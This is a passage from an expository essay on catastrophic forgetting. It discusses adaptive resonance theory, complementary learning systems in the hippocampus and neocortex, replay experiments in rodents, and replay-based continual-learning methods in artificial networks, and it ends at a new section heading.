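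ART learns fast. Carpenter and colleagues report that Fuzzy ARTMAP needed five passes through a benchmark's data, while a network trained by gradient descent needed 20,000. ART has also had practical uses. In *Admiring the Great Mountain*, Wunsch (2019) describes a system he helped to develop, based on ART 1, that retrieved existing part designs for the Boeing 777. The method still has users. A Python package of ART models, AdaptiveResonanceLib, came out in 2025, and *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) studies how well Fuzzy ARTMAP withstands inputs altered to fool it when data arrive in a stream.

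One objection to ART is that it avoids overwriting by adding units. A lecture slide titled *The stability-plasticity dilemma* calls ART a partial solution for this reason and because it doesn't allow forgetting. At the highest vigilance, Fuzzy ART with complement coding is in effect French's lookup table, with a row for every distinct input. Grossberg replies that the number of categories scales well with the complexity of the data.

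The theorem doesn't usefully limit the number of categories. In Fuzzy ART, each category is a box in the space of possible inputs. With $M$ features and vigilance $\rho$, the box's sides add up to at most $M(1-\rho)$. Its volume is therefore at most $(1-\rho)^M$, and covering the whole space takes at least $1/(1-\rho)^M$ boxes. At a vigilance of 0.4, that means at least three boxes for two features, but more than $10^{22}$ for a hundred. Real data fill only a tiny part of the space, so a network can need far fewer, but the number depends on the data.

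In *Distributed ART*, Carpenter (1997) offered another reply, a family of models that spread each category over many units and still learn fast and stably. However, Brito da Silva and colleagues still listed distributed representations among ART's open problems in 2019.

The order of the inputs also affects how an adaptive resonance theory (ART) network groups them. Suppose the patterns are A = (1,1,0,0), B = (0,1,1,0) and C = (0,0,1,1), with a vigilance of 0.5 and no complement coding. In the order A, B, C, the network groups A with B and leaves C on its own. In the reverse order, it groups B with C. Both groupings are stable, so the network never revises the one it happened to form.

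Researchers have built variants to reduce order dependence, including the one in *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (2019). *Incremental cluster validity index-guided online learning for performance and robustness* (2021) tested several that use a running score of how good the categories are. Order had fairly little effect on most of them, but one produced too many categories when the classes arrived one after another. Order dependence therefore seems manageable, but reducing it requires extra mechanisms. Someone must still choose the vigilance, which Brito da Silva and colleagues consider as difficult as choosing the number of categories directly.

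The most serious limitation is that the basic algorithm doesn't learn its own features. A bar at the left of a picture, (1,1,0,0), and the same bar at the right, (0,0,1,1), share no active pixels, so the algorithm wouldn't group them at any vigilance above zero. Deep networks can recognise the bar in either place because they learn intermediate features. Grossberg acknowledges that the input to ART would not generally be raw pixels, and his larger brain models have further stages that learn to recognise objects at any position or size.

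An engineer can instead use a trained deep network to supply the features. If that network stays fixed, the stored categories are safe, but the system cannot learn new kinds of feature. If it keeps learning by gradient descent, the same picture will later produce different features and may no longer match the prototype it helped to form. ART's theorem doesn't rule out this mismatch, because it covers only the prototypes and not the features they depend on.

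## Why would a brain need both a fast and a slow learning system?

In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described HM, a man who had lost large parts of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue on both sides of his brain in an operation for epilepsy. HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his intelligence was intact and he seemed to remember the more distant past normally.

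Neurologists call this loss of recent but not older memories graded retrograde amnesia. McClelland and colleagues, who based their 1995 theory of two learning systems on this pattern, report that the affected period extends back 15 years or more in some severe cases.

The clearest evidence comes from animals, because an experimenter can choose when the damage happens. In 1992 Kim and Fanselow put rats in an unfamiliar box, gave them 15 pairings of a tone with a shock, and damaged the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats operated on after one day showed hardly any fear of the box, and fear increased with the delay. The same rats still feared the tone, so they had not lost fear in general. Zola-Morgan and Squire found a similar gradient in monkeys over weeks.

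Animals without a hippocampus remember older events better than recent ones. This would not happen if the brain simply stored every memory twice from the start, in a hippocampal copy that fades quickly and a neocortical copy that fades slowly. So the memory must change while the hippocampus is intact. The human evidence is less clear. People who had just had electroconvulsive treatment recalled older television shows better than recent ones, for example, but their depression may have kept them from storing the recent shows properly.

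### Why the neocortex should learn slowly

McClelland and colleagues used the behaviour of artificial networks to explain why the brain doesn't store memories in the neocortex straight away, and why moving them there takes so long. They called the hippocampus and neocortex complementary learning systems because each does something that would interfere with what the other does.

Much useful knowledge is about regularities that no single experience reveals, so a learner has to average over many. The simplest way is to keep an estimate $w$ and move it part of the way towards each new experience $x$:

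$$w \leftarrow w + \epsilon\,(x - w)$$

With a learning rate $\epsilon$ of 1, every experience replaces the estimate completely. With a smaller rate, the estimate reflects a longer stretch of the past. If experiences vary independently around a fixed average with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimate settles at

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2-\epsilon}\,\sigma^2$$

At a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by 58% of the spread of single experiences. At 0.01 it is off by only 7%, but it takes 69 experiences to move halfway to a new average. A learner at that rate would be very bad at remembering where it had left something that morning. McClelland and colleagues cite a model of the visual system for which Linsker had to sample about 8,000 input patterns just to find the right direction for the weight changes.

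Networks with hidden layers have another reason to learn slowly. Gradient descent calculates the best change to each weight as if the others stayed fixed. If all the weights change a lot at once, some changes undo the benefit of others.

### The penguin simulation

McClelland and colleagues tested the drawbacks of fast learning on the network described earlier, which came to represent the sparrow much like the robin and the canary. David Rumelhart had designed it to answer questions about living things. Given a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it outputs a set of completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through its training facts, the network had grouped the trees, flowers, birds and fish without being directly taught to.

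The researchers then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. They trained it on the penguin facts alone in one version and mixed those facts with everything it had learned before in the other, using the same learning rate in both.

The network learned the penguin facts quickly when it was trained on them alone. But as it did, it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish can do everything on the penguin's list, but its answers about birds got much worse. When the penguin facts were mixed with the others, the network needed many more presentations of the penguin, partly because each one had less effect. It eventually learned the penguin facts with only a slight disturbance to the rest.

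Both versions used the same learning rate, so it was the old facts in the mixture that protected the old knowledge. Lowering the rate without mixing in old facts would mostly have delayed the damage, as it would for the two-weight unit described earlier.

In the theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience at once in its own synapses and later reactivates it many times, including during sleep. Each reactivation changes the neocortex a little. Because these reactivations are interspersed with other experiences, the neocortex learns the event gradually alongside them, even if it happened only once. If the hippocampal trace fades before this process is finished, details unique to the event are lost, but what it had in common with other events tends to survive.

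The theory is less definite about where the old material in the mixture comes from. McClelland and colleagues suggest that it comes from the outside world, reminiscence and perhaps spontaneous reactivation in the neocortex. When they modelled Kim and Fanselow's rats, they assumed a steady supply of it. Their small network received 20 background associations once per simulated day, plus the new association for as long as the hippocampus was intact. The network performed better the longer the delay before the hippocampus was damaged, and its results stayed within the experiment's error bars. This is a modest success, because they had adjusted the learning rate to fit the data and the program supplied what the hippocampus was supposed to contribute.

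### How the hippocampus keeps memories apart

Fast learning would seem to risk more interference than slow learning. According to the theory, the hippocampus limits this risk by using sparse patterns, much like those French tried to produce by sharpening. In any one situation, a far smaller share of cells fires in the hippocampus than in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies most of its input. Many hippocampal cells fire only for a combination of cues. A rat's "place cell", for instance, responds to a particular location, but often only during a particular task.

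When cells respond to combinations of features, similar situations produce more distinct patterns of activity, an effect called pattern separation. Suppose two situations have ten features each and share eight of them. If each cell responds to a single feature, the two patterns overlap by 80%. If each cell instead needs a particular set of three features, each situation can activate 120 kinds of cell, and the two situations share 56 of these, or 47%. With sets of five features, the overlap is 22%.

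The hippocampus must also be able to recover a whole memory from part of it, which is called pattern completion. In the theory, cells that were active together strengthen their connections with each other, so activating some of them tends to reactivate the rest. The hippocampus then sends the completed pattern back to the neocortex.

Separating memories reduces generalisation, as French's critics worried. A brain with only a hippocampus would remember each bird it had met but learn little about birds in general. A brain with two systems can keep memories separate in one and generalise from overlapping memories in the other.

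### Rats that learn in one trial

*Schemas and memory consolidation* (Tse, Langston and colleagues, 2007) challenged the theory's claim that the neocortex learns slowly. The researchers trained rats to find food in a large arena where each of six flavours had its own hiding place. Each rat tasted one flavour in the start box as a cue for where to dig. The rats took about a month to learn the six pairs of flavour and place. The researchers then introduced two new flavours in new places, for a single trial each, and the rats remembered both the next day.

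Two days after that single trial, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats still remembered the new pairs as well as the old ones, although the theory at the time predicted they would forget the new ones. They could not learn any more pairs. In a separate group, destroying the hippocampus only three hours after the trial erased the new memories.

Tse and colleagues concluded that the month of training had built a "schema", a framework of related knowledge into which the neocortex could quickly fit something new. In another room, where the pairing of flavours and places kept changing, rats got plenty of practice but did not learn new pairs in one trial, so familiarity with the arena was not enough.

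Critics suggested that changes within the cortex had stabilised over the two days, without any transfer between brain systems. Tse's group rejected this in *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation* (2008) and proposed experiments to settle the question. In *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), they found that learning new pairs strongly activated genes linked to synaptic change in part of the prefrontal cortex, and that drugs aimed at that area prevented both new learning and recall. They argued that this challenged the division between a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning cortex.

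McClelland (2013) used the old network to reply in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*. He noted that the penguin had been a special case because it contradicted what the network had learned about birds. He then trained the network on either a trout, which behaves like other fish, or a cardinal, which behaves like other birds. Training on either one alone was fast and did little harm to what the network had already learned.

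For a closer comparison with the rats, he also invented creatures that mixed plant and animal traits. The table gives the average error on the most informative outputs, such as "fish" or "swim".

| New item | Error before training | Error after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trout or cardinal | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Invented creatures | 0.86 | 0.83 |

McClelland traced the difference to whether successive corrections agreed, since the initial errors were almost equally large and the learning rate was the same. For the weights leading from the inputs to the network's internal representation of each item, he divided the net change by the total size of the separate changes. A weight that moves up three times by the same amount scores 1, and one that moves up, down and up again by that amount scores a third. The trout and cardinal runs scored 0.93, and the invented creatures scored 0.27. To learn about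 a trout, the network mostly had to attach a new name to a pattern it already used for fish, so the corrections largely agreed. Corrections about what the penguin is moved its representation towards the birds, while corrections about what it can do moved it towards the fish.

This seems to me the right kind of answer, though it came after the fact and leans on a convenience of the network.

In McClelland's network, each item has its own input unit, so changing the weights from that unit cannot disturb any other item. Real inputs overlap, and McClelland acknowledges that his network is far simpler than a cortex. Still, the rats needed a hippocampus to learn the new pairs at all, which supports the idea of a separate fast system. But the theory had to drop the claim that the neocortex always learns slowly, because its speed depends on what it has already learned.

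### Should every memory move?

In the 1995 theory, the hippocampus stores memories temporarily. Other researchers doubt that this is true of all memories, because some patients with hippocampal damage lose old memories as badly as recent ones. According to multiple trace theory, the most detailed parts of a remembered event stay in the hippocampus permanently, while the neocortex keeps a more general version. Tse and colleagues saw their result as evidence against this theory, because their rats remembered exact places without a hippocampus.

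In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) propose that what matters is how predictable an experience is. In their model, a "teacher" represents the environment and produces examples using a fixed rule plus random noise. A "notebook", representing the hippocampus, immediately stores each example in a sparse pattern. A "student", representing the neocortex, learns the rule by gradient descent as the notebook replays the examples.

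If there is no noise, more replay always helps. With noise, the student first learns the rule and then starts to overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in its examples and gets worse at predicting new cases.

A version with a single weight shows the trade-off. Let the true weight be $\bar{w}$, and suppose the stored examples point to $\bar{w} + n$, where $n$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the student starts at zero and stops after covering a fraction $s$ of the distance, its expected squared error is

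$$(1-s)^2\,\bar{w}^2 + s^2\sigma^2$$

This is smallest at $s = \bar{w}^2/(\bar{w}^2+\sigma^2)$. In the table, $\bar{w}$ is 1, so a student that has learned nothing has an error of 1.

| Signal-to-noise ratio ($\bar{w}^2/\sigma^2$) | Best fraction to transfer | Error at that point | Error after full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.95 | 20 |

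Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain stops transferring a memory to the neocortex once further transfer would harm generalisation, and the rest stays in the hippocampus. In one of their examples, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. The fact that birds can catch fish is worth moving to the neocortex, but the fact that her father's shirt matched the strawberries isn't, though she may remember it. An arbitrary fact, such as the name of a capital city, can still be worth moving because it will be just as true next time.

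The proposal would explain why studies of amnesia disagree. It predicts that damage to the notebook causes graded amnesia for predictable material, with recent memories suffering most, and equally severe amnesia for unpredictable material however old the memories are. If the student has already learned a lot of related material, there may be no amnesia, which resembles the schema effect. But nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of the material in a real experiment, so the theory is easy to fit to past results. Sun and colleagues call the match with past experiments "intriguing but inconclusive". They also don't identify how a brain would estimate predictability and stop consolidating.

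Their model also gives a different reason for having two systems. The teacher's rule never changes, so there is no old task to forget. The notebook helps because it lets the student go over a limited set of examples repeatedly, while a student without a notebook sees each example once. The advantage was largest when there were about as many stored examples as weights, which is also when unlimited replay caused the worst overfitting.

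### Artificial networks with two memories

Engineers have borrowed the idea of two speeds more readily than the rest of the theory. *FSC-Net* (2025) trains a fast network on each new task with a high learning rate. A slow network then learns from stored examples of past tasks and is trained to reproduce the fast network's outputs, a technique called distillation. The slow network retains old tasks better, and the fast one captures what is specific to recent tasks.

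However, the fast network is an ordinary network with overlapping patterns, so it is not much like a hippocampus, and nothing in its design stops it from forgetting. The store of old examples does the hippocampus's job. Finding out what the second network adds would require comparing the pair with a single network that has the same store and the same amount of training.

*Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) applies the idea to predicting where vehicles will go. Its method, Dual-LS, trains one working model and keeps two copies whose weights are running averages of the working model's weights, one over a shorter period and one over a longer period. If a copy keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update, its original weights still make up about 90% of the average after 100 updates. When the working model trains on a stored example,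 the program checks which copy predicts that example better and moves the working model's prediction towards that copy's.

The slow copy does the kind of averaging that McClelland and colleagues had in mind. The fast copy is also an average, so it learns things only after the working model does, whereas a hippocampus learns them before the neocortex.

Hongming Zhang, Ke Sun and colleagues at the University of Alberta developed FAME, a method for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). According to *强化学习大本营新作*, a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, a fast learner masters each new task and a "meta learner" merges the result into long-term knowledge. The merging step minimises a measure of forgetting that gives most weight to the situations the system met in earlier tasks.

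Before each task, a statistical test also determines whether the fast learner starts from the meta learner's knowledge, from the previous task, or from random weights. Old knowledge can thus speed up learning when it fits the new task, as a schema does, and the system can discard it when it would interfere.

On two sets of video games and a set of robot-arm tasks, FAME beat six alternatives on average performance, forgetting and transfer to new tasks. Its lead grew as the tasks went on. When the researchers varied the parts separately, they found that FAME needed both the choice of starting point and the merging step. That is better evidence for a second learner than comparing whole systems would be. But it doesn't show that the biological explanation is right, because the fast learner needs long practice on each task, while a hippocampus can store an event that happened once.

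### Would perfect retention be enough?

All these methods try to stop a network from losing what it has learned. If one succeeded completely, would the network be as good as one trained on everything at once?

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, tested this by splitting collections of pictures at random into four parts, so that the parts differed only in which pictures they contained. They trained one network on the parts in turn. To imitate perfect retention, they saved a copy of it after each part and pooled the features learned by all the copies. For comparison, they trained another network at each stage on all the pictures so far. They judged every system by how well a simple classifier, trained on all the data, could use its features.

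The pooled copies did better than the plain sequential network, which had forgotten some useful features. But they always did worse than the network that saw old and new pictures together. This held for training with labels and for two methods that learn without labels. The network that saw both had also gone through four rounds of training, so a loss of plasticity over repeated training can't explain the gap.

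Hess and colleagues attribute the difference to "co-observation", which means training on the data together. A network tends to learn the simplest features that work on the data it is currently training on. If most of the cats in one batch are on sofas, the network can use the sofa to identify a cat, but remembering that clue perfectly won't help it recognise cats on lawns in another batch. Only training on both batches at once penalises reliance on the sofa and rewards the use of features the cats have in common.

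They also trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones in clean pictures and small digits from large ones in noisy pictures. They then tested the networks on telling odd from even in noisy pictures, a combination clearly missing from the training. Joint training again did best, because it let the network apply what it had learned about noise to the other task.

With about 3% of each earlier part stored, replay fell short of the pooled copies. It matched them at 15%, and at 30% it closed half of the remaining gap to joint training. The amount of training was fixed, so the gain came from the mixture of old and new data, not from extra practice. McClelland and colleagues had likewise argued that mixed learning helps the neocortex find structure as well as preventing interference.

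Later learning cannot improve the earlier copies, so the pooled copies only approximate a perfect learner, though a check suggested that this mattered little. The experiments also used image networks of moderate size, and Hess and colleagues don't claim that the effect is as large as forgetting usually is.

Distillation from the previous network, without stored examples, did about as well as the pooled copies. An old network's outputs can only preserve features that the network had already learned.

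## Does replaying old experience protect it?

Mixing old examples with new ones prevents most forgetting, but the learner needs a source of old examples. Brains may get them from replay, the reactivation of earlier experience during rest, and the theory of two learning systems relies on replay. Artificial networks clearly benefit from it, but it is harder to establish that brains use it to prevent forgetting.

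### What sleeping rats replay

Neuroscientists can observe replay because each place cell in the hippocampus fires mainly in one part of the animal's surroundings. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once in each of three rats. Each rat was recorded for about 20 minutes at a time as it slept, looked for food in a box or on a track, and slept again. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of cells tended to fire within a tenth of a second of each other.

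Pairs of cells whose preferred places were less than 16 centimetres apart fired together more in the sleep after the task than in the sleep before it. Pairs with separate places showed no such increase. The comparison with the earlier sleep rules out the possibility that these cells always fire together.

The effect faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, meaning roughly 37% of it remained after 12 minutes. This estimate is rough because Wilson and McNaughton fitted each curve to three points. The effect was strongest during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts in which many hippocampal cells fire almost at once. Later experiments with rats on tracks showed that the cells also fire in the same order as they did along the route.

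### Interrupting the ripples

These recordings don't show that replay has any effect. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning*, a 2010 study, found that rats learned less well when experimenters disrupted their ripples. However, the electrical pulses used in such experiments might have impaired learning in some other way.

van de Ven, Trouche and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Offline Reactivation Consolidates Recently Formed Cell Assembly Patterns during Sharp Wave-Ripples*, used light instead. They gave mice a light-sensitive protein that let them silence the main hippocampal cells within about three milliseconds. Each mouse explored an enclosure for 25 minutes, rested for an hour in its sleep box and then returned to the same enclosure. Some enclosures were new to the mouse and others were familiar. In some of the rest periods, a computer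 detected ripples as they began and switched on the light.

The researchers looked for groups of cells that repeatedly fired together within 25 milliseconds. They found 521 such patterns in 93 recording blocks, and 72% were stronger during rest after exploring than during rest beforehand. They then measured how strongly each pattern returned on the second visit.

Silencing the ripples weakened the return of patterns from new enclosures but not from familiar ones. The same number of light pulses at random times did less harm, so the timing mattered. About 40% of the patterns from new enclosures kept getting stronger throughout the first visit, while the rest mostly settled within a few minutes.

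| Pattern | Variation in its return that replay accounted for | Effect of silencing ripples |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar enclosure | 0% | none detected |
| New enclosure, settled early | 0% | none detected |
| New enclosure, kept strengthening | 21% | fell to the level seen in a different enclosure |

So most of the new patterns didn't need replay, at least over an hour. The mice also had nothing to remember except the enclosure, so the experiment measured whether brain activity returned, not whether the animals forgot anything.

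Igor Gridchyn, Jozsef Csicsvari and colleagues tested memory directly in an experiment described in IST Austria's *The librarian of memory* (2020). Rats learned where food was hidden on two boards. While they slept, a program identified which board the hippocampus was replaying and interrupted replay of only one. The rats later had trouble finding the food on that board but not on the other. On the board whose replay was interrupted, the cells that had represented the food locations no longer fired there, but the same combination of cells fired again once the rats had relearned the task.

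Csicsvari concluded that replay isn't needed to store a memory, only to find it again. The same combination returned, which supports his conclusion, since rats learning from scratch might well have used a different one. The weakened patterns in the mouse experiment could also have been intact but harder to reach.

In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) disrupted ripples in awake rats and found no effect on memory. Replay during sleep may matter more, or the rats may have had other ways to remember the locations.

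### New memories or old ones?

In the standard computer simulations, replay mixes old and new material. *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025) tested whether sleeping mice do this. Mice sleep with their eyes open, so Chang, Tang and colleagues could track their pupils. During non-REM sleep, the pupils alternately shrank and widened. Replay of recent experiences dominated when the pupils were small, and replay of older ones was more common when they were large.

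Disrupting ripples while the mice's pupils were small impaired memory of what the mice had just learned. It didn't affect memory of what they had learned earlier, according to NIMH's *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*. Disrupting ripples while the pupils were large had no effect on behaviour.

The brain therefore seems to replay old and new memories in separate periods instead of mixing them at random. If the periods are short, alternating between them could still have much the same effect as mixing, as in the two-weight unit. More importantly, these experiments all found that replay helps new memories, but none has shown that it protects old knowledge while an animal learns something else, which is what engineers use it for. Replay may still protect old knowledge in ways the experiments missed. An hour or a night without replay might be too short to harm an old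 memory, and the memory might by then have other copies in the neocortex.

Other evidence suggests that replay helps carry memories into the neocortex. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes an experiment by Maingret and colleagues in which rats had too little time to learn the positions of two objects properly. The rats remembered the positions if the experimenters stimulated the prefrontal cortex whenever a ripple occurred during later sleep. But in another study, the visual cortex sometimes replayed a route without any detectable contribution from the hippocampus.

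Gonzalez, Vöröslakos and colleagues (2026) at New York University studied how the hippocampus passes signals to the neocortex. They recorded hundreds of cells at once in six mice running along a track for water, according to Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal CA1 Hub Safeguards Past Knowledge*. About a quarter of the cells in CA1, the part of the hippocampus that sends signals on to the cortex, handled both incoming and outgoing signals. These cells fired in one set of combinations with CA3, an earlier stage in the hippocampus, and in a different set with the retrosplenial cortex, which is important for navigation.

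Patterns that share cells don't have to interfere with each other. If each number is a cell's firing rate minus its average, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two cells but have a dot product of zero. During later sleep, reactivation of the incoming combinations was correlated with replay, but reactivation of the outgoing ones wasn't. The researchers suggest that this lets the hippocampus keep learning while the cortex receives a more stable signal. That would be one way to address the dilemma, but the evidence comes from recordings, which can't show that the arrangement protects old memories.

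### How to replay without a hippocampus

The simplest way to replay experience in an artificial network is to store some old examples. At each training step on a new task, the program mixes a few stored examples with the new ones and reduces the error on the whole mixture. The error formula then includes terms for the old tasks, which are missing when the network trains only on new examples.

The store usually has a fixed size, so the program also needs a rule for what to keep. In reservoir sampling, a program with room for $K$ examples saves the first $K$. It then saves the $i$-th example with probability $K/i$, replacing a stored example chosen at random. At any point, every example so far has the same chance of being in the store, and the method doesn't require task boundaries to be marked.

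In 1995, the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed a way to replay old learning without storing old examples. Before the network learns a new task, the program feeds it random inputs and records its outputs. It then mixes these input-output pairs, called "pseudopatterns", with the new examples, so the network practises its old responses while learning the new task.

Pseudopatterns can protect a network's wrong or unneeded answers along with its useful ones, as the two-weight unit shows. After learning task A, the unit had weights (1, 1). It then had to learn task B, in which the input (1, 0) should give 0. The old unit's answers to the random inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 1, 1 and 2, and the first of these contradicts B. If the program gives equal weight to B and the three pseudopatterns, the weights with the smallest total squared error are (0.6, 1.2). The answer to A is then 1.8 instead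 of 2, and the answer to B is 0.6 instead of 0. Replaying A itself would have led to (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

A larger network has more room to satisfy both sets of demands, but random inputs become less informative. Random pixels look like static, and a network's outputs for static reveal little about how it classifies photographs. Generative replay instead trains a second network, the generator, to imitate the old inputs. Shin and colleagues proposed a version in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017). They call the main network the "solver", and the solver and generator together a "scholar". The procedure for each new task is as follows:

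1. The old generator produces imitations of earlier inputs, and the old solver labels them.
2. A new solver trains on these labelled imitations mixed with the real examples of the new task.
3. A new generator trains on the same mixture of inputs, so that it can later imitate both the old tasks and the new one.

Shin and colleagues argued that the hippocampus is more like a generator than a store of recordings. Some animal evidence fits this view. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe replays of routes that join pieces the animal had experienced separately, and of routes through an area it had seen but never entered.

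However, the generator also learns one task after another, and from the second task on it trains partly on its own imitations, so its mistakes can accumulate. If each round preserved 95% of what mattered about the first task, only about 60% would be left after ten rounds. The solver can also mislabel the imitations. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) suggests avoiding this by having the generator produce examples of a chosen class, so the label is known in advance.

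Complicated pictures are hard to imitate pixel by pixel, so in 2020 van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias had a network use its own feedback connections to generate the hidden activity that pictures would produce. These imitations were simpler, and the method worked on a class-incremental test with 100 kinds of object without storing any pictures.

### Sleep without examples

Maxim Bazhenov's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, imitated sleep more closely in two studies. Golden and colleagues (2022) trained a network of simulated nerve cells to collect one pattern of particles in a virtual world and then another. Training on the second task alone erased what the network had learned about the first. When the researchers broke up that training with sleep-like periods, in which random activity drove the network and its synapses kept changing, the synaptic weights moved towards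 values that worked for both tasks.

Tadros and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to ordinary image networks. After each task, they temporarily replaced the network's units with ones that either fire or stay silent, and fed it noise based on the average brightness of each pixel. A simple rule strengthened a connection when the units at both ends fired together and weakened it when only the receiving unit fired. This recovered some of the accuracy lost on old tasks, but much less than training on all the data together would have.

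It is surprising that this works, because the network receives no old examples and no correct answers. The likely explanation is that noise tends to reactivate groups of strongly connected units, including those left over from old tasks. But this kind of sleep can't restore knowledge that training has completely overwritten, because it only strengthens what is still in the weights.

### How little replay is enough?

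A network can keep what it has learned without repeating all its old training. The talk *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (van de Ven, 2026) presents results from the 2020 study showing that replaying just a few old examples can be enough on the five pairs of handwritten digits. Van de Ven's explanation is that learning something is harder than not forgetting it.

The two-weight unit shows why. Its weights already solve A when training on B begins, so a replayed example of A only has to correct the damage B has done since the last replay. The table compares two schedules over 30 training steps, with the learning rate still 0.5.

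| | A on every second step | A on every sixth step |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replays | 15 | 5 |
| Lowest answer to A along the way (correct: 2) | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Final answer to A | 2 | 2 |
| Final answer to B (correct: 0) | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With a third as many replays, the result was nearly the same, but performance on A temporarily dropped further. Van de Ven and others have found such temporary drops in real networks even with full replay.

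A network that replays only a few examples per step may still need a large store of them, because it can memorise the examples in a very small store and forget the rest of the task. The digits are also an easy case. In the experiments by Hess and colleagues described earlier, replay needed to store 15% of the old data to match perfect retention.

The amount of replay also has to grow with the number of tasks. If a network practises each old task as much as the new one, its tenth task takes ten times as much training as its first, and all ten together take 5.5 times as much as they would without replay. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* notes that generating a fixed number of examples keeps the amount of training per task constant but allows some forgetting, though not catastrophic forgetting.

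### When more replay hurts

Replay can also make a network less plastic. Suppose a single weight should be 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, and all the inputs are 1. With $n$ new examples and $s$ replayed ones, the weight with the smallest squared error is

$$w = \frac{n}{n+s}$$

Without replay, the weight reaches 1, which solves the new task. It reaches only 0.95 when the network replays 5% as many old examples as new ones, and 0.67 when it replays half as many. A network with more weights can often, but not always, avoid this compromise between the old and new tasks.

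He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, measured how replay affects the learning of new tasks in image networks. On a sequence of 20 tasks, the error on the last task just after training rose from 1.01 without replay to 1.05 with a 5% store and 1.27 with a 50% store. They also tested seven existing methods on another image dataset, increasing the store from 2,000 to 10,000 examples. Accuracy on the current task fell in five of them, for instance from 84.6% to 80.2% in iCaRL, but rose in the other two.

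Part of this decline may occur because replay keeps the old classes as possible answers, not because the network learns the new ones less well. A network that has forgotten all the old classes can't mistake a new picture for one of them, which makes the new task artificially easy.

He and colleagues also found that extra replay eventually brought little further benefit to old tasks, and sometimes increased the error on them. They derived formulas for linear networks to explain these results, but some of the formulas imply that replay has no effect on memory of old tasks when a network has fewer weights than training examples. This conflicts with the single-weight example, where more replay moves the weight towards the old answer, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

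The timing of replay also matters. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, compared the usual mixing of old and new examples with learning the new task fully and then reviewing the old tasks one at a time. In their analysis of linear networks with more weights than examples, reviewing afterwards worked better when the tasks were dissimilar. They attribute this to old and new examples pushing the weights in contradictory directions. Their hybrid method, which mixes in similar old tasks and reviews dissimilar ones afterwards, outperformed plain mixing in deep networks.

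Reviewing an old task after learning a new one is closer to what animals do, since much of their replay comes after the experience, but it isn't always better than mixing the two. In the two-weight unit, reviewing A after learning B leaves the answer to B off by 0.5, whereas mixing A and B solves both tasks.

### Copying the brain's replay more closely

Most algorithms choose old examples at random, but brains seem to be more selective. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues report that replay favours new places and rewarded choices, though it sometimes covers places the animal has avoided or not visited recently. *Engram neurons*, a review of how the brain stores memories, adds that replay often favours the memories most at risk of fading.

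There are also good reasons for a network to replay old examples selectively. An example that the network still answers perfectly produces no error, so replaying it changes nothing. In tests by He and colleagues, careful selection reduced the harm to new learning. With random selection, a 50% store raised the error on new tasks from 0.196 to 0.382. With "herding", which picks examples whose average is close to the average of their class, the error rose only from 0.195 to 0.218. But herding selects typical examples, while the brain seems to favor new, rewarding or fragile ones, so these results aren't evidence for the brain's rule.

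Prioritised experience replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015 for networks that learn from rewards, is a closer match. It replays surprising experiences more often, and it beat random replay on 41 of 49 video games. This shows that it can make a network learn a single game faster or better, but not that it helps the network remember old games.

Hippocampal replay is also about 20 times faster than the original experience. Places that a rat passed two seconds apart are replayed a tenth of a second apart, which may be close enough for synapses to link them. A standard image network wouldn't benefit from this compression, because it learns from separate pictures and gradient descent doesn't require events to happen close together in time.

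Some replay runs backwards, and copying this order has a clear advantage. Suppose a learner has walked through five places to a reward. It keeps an estimate of future reward for each place and updates it using the estimate for the next place. If all the estimates start at zero, one forward replay changes only the estimate for the last place, so it takes five forward replays to change the estimate for the first. One backward replay updates all five. But this, too, speeds up learning from a reward and doesn't in itself prevent forgetting.

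### Storage and privacy

Small pictures need little storage. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 3 kilobytes, so 2,000 of them take about 6 megabytes, often less than the network itself. Large photographs or video need far more, and the extra training can be a bigger burden than the storage.

The law or an agreement with the people concerned sometimes forbids keeping the data, as with some medical records. Shin and colleagues give privacy as one reason to use a generator, since it can replay old tasks without access to the original data. Some privacy risk remains, because a generator can memorise and reproduce some of its training examples.

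## Do people forget in the way networks do?

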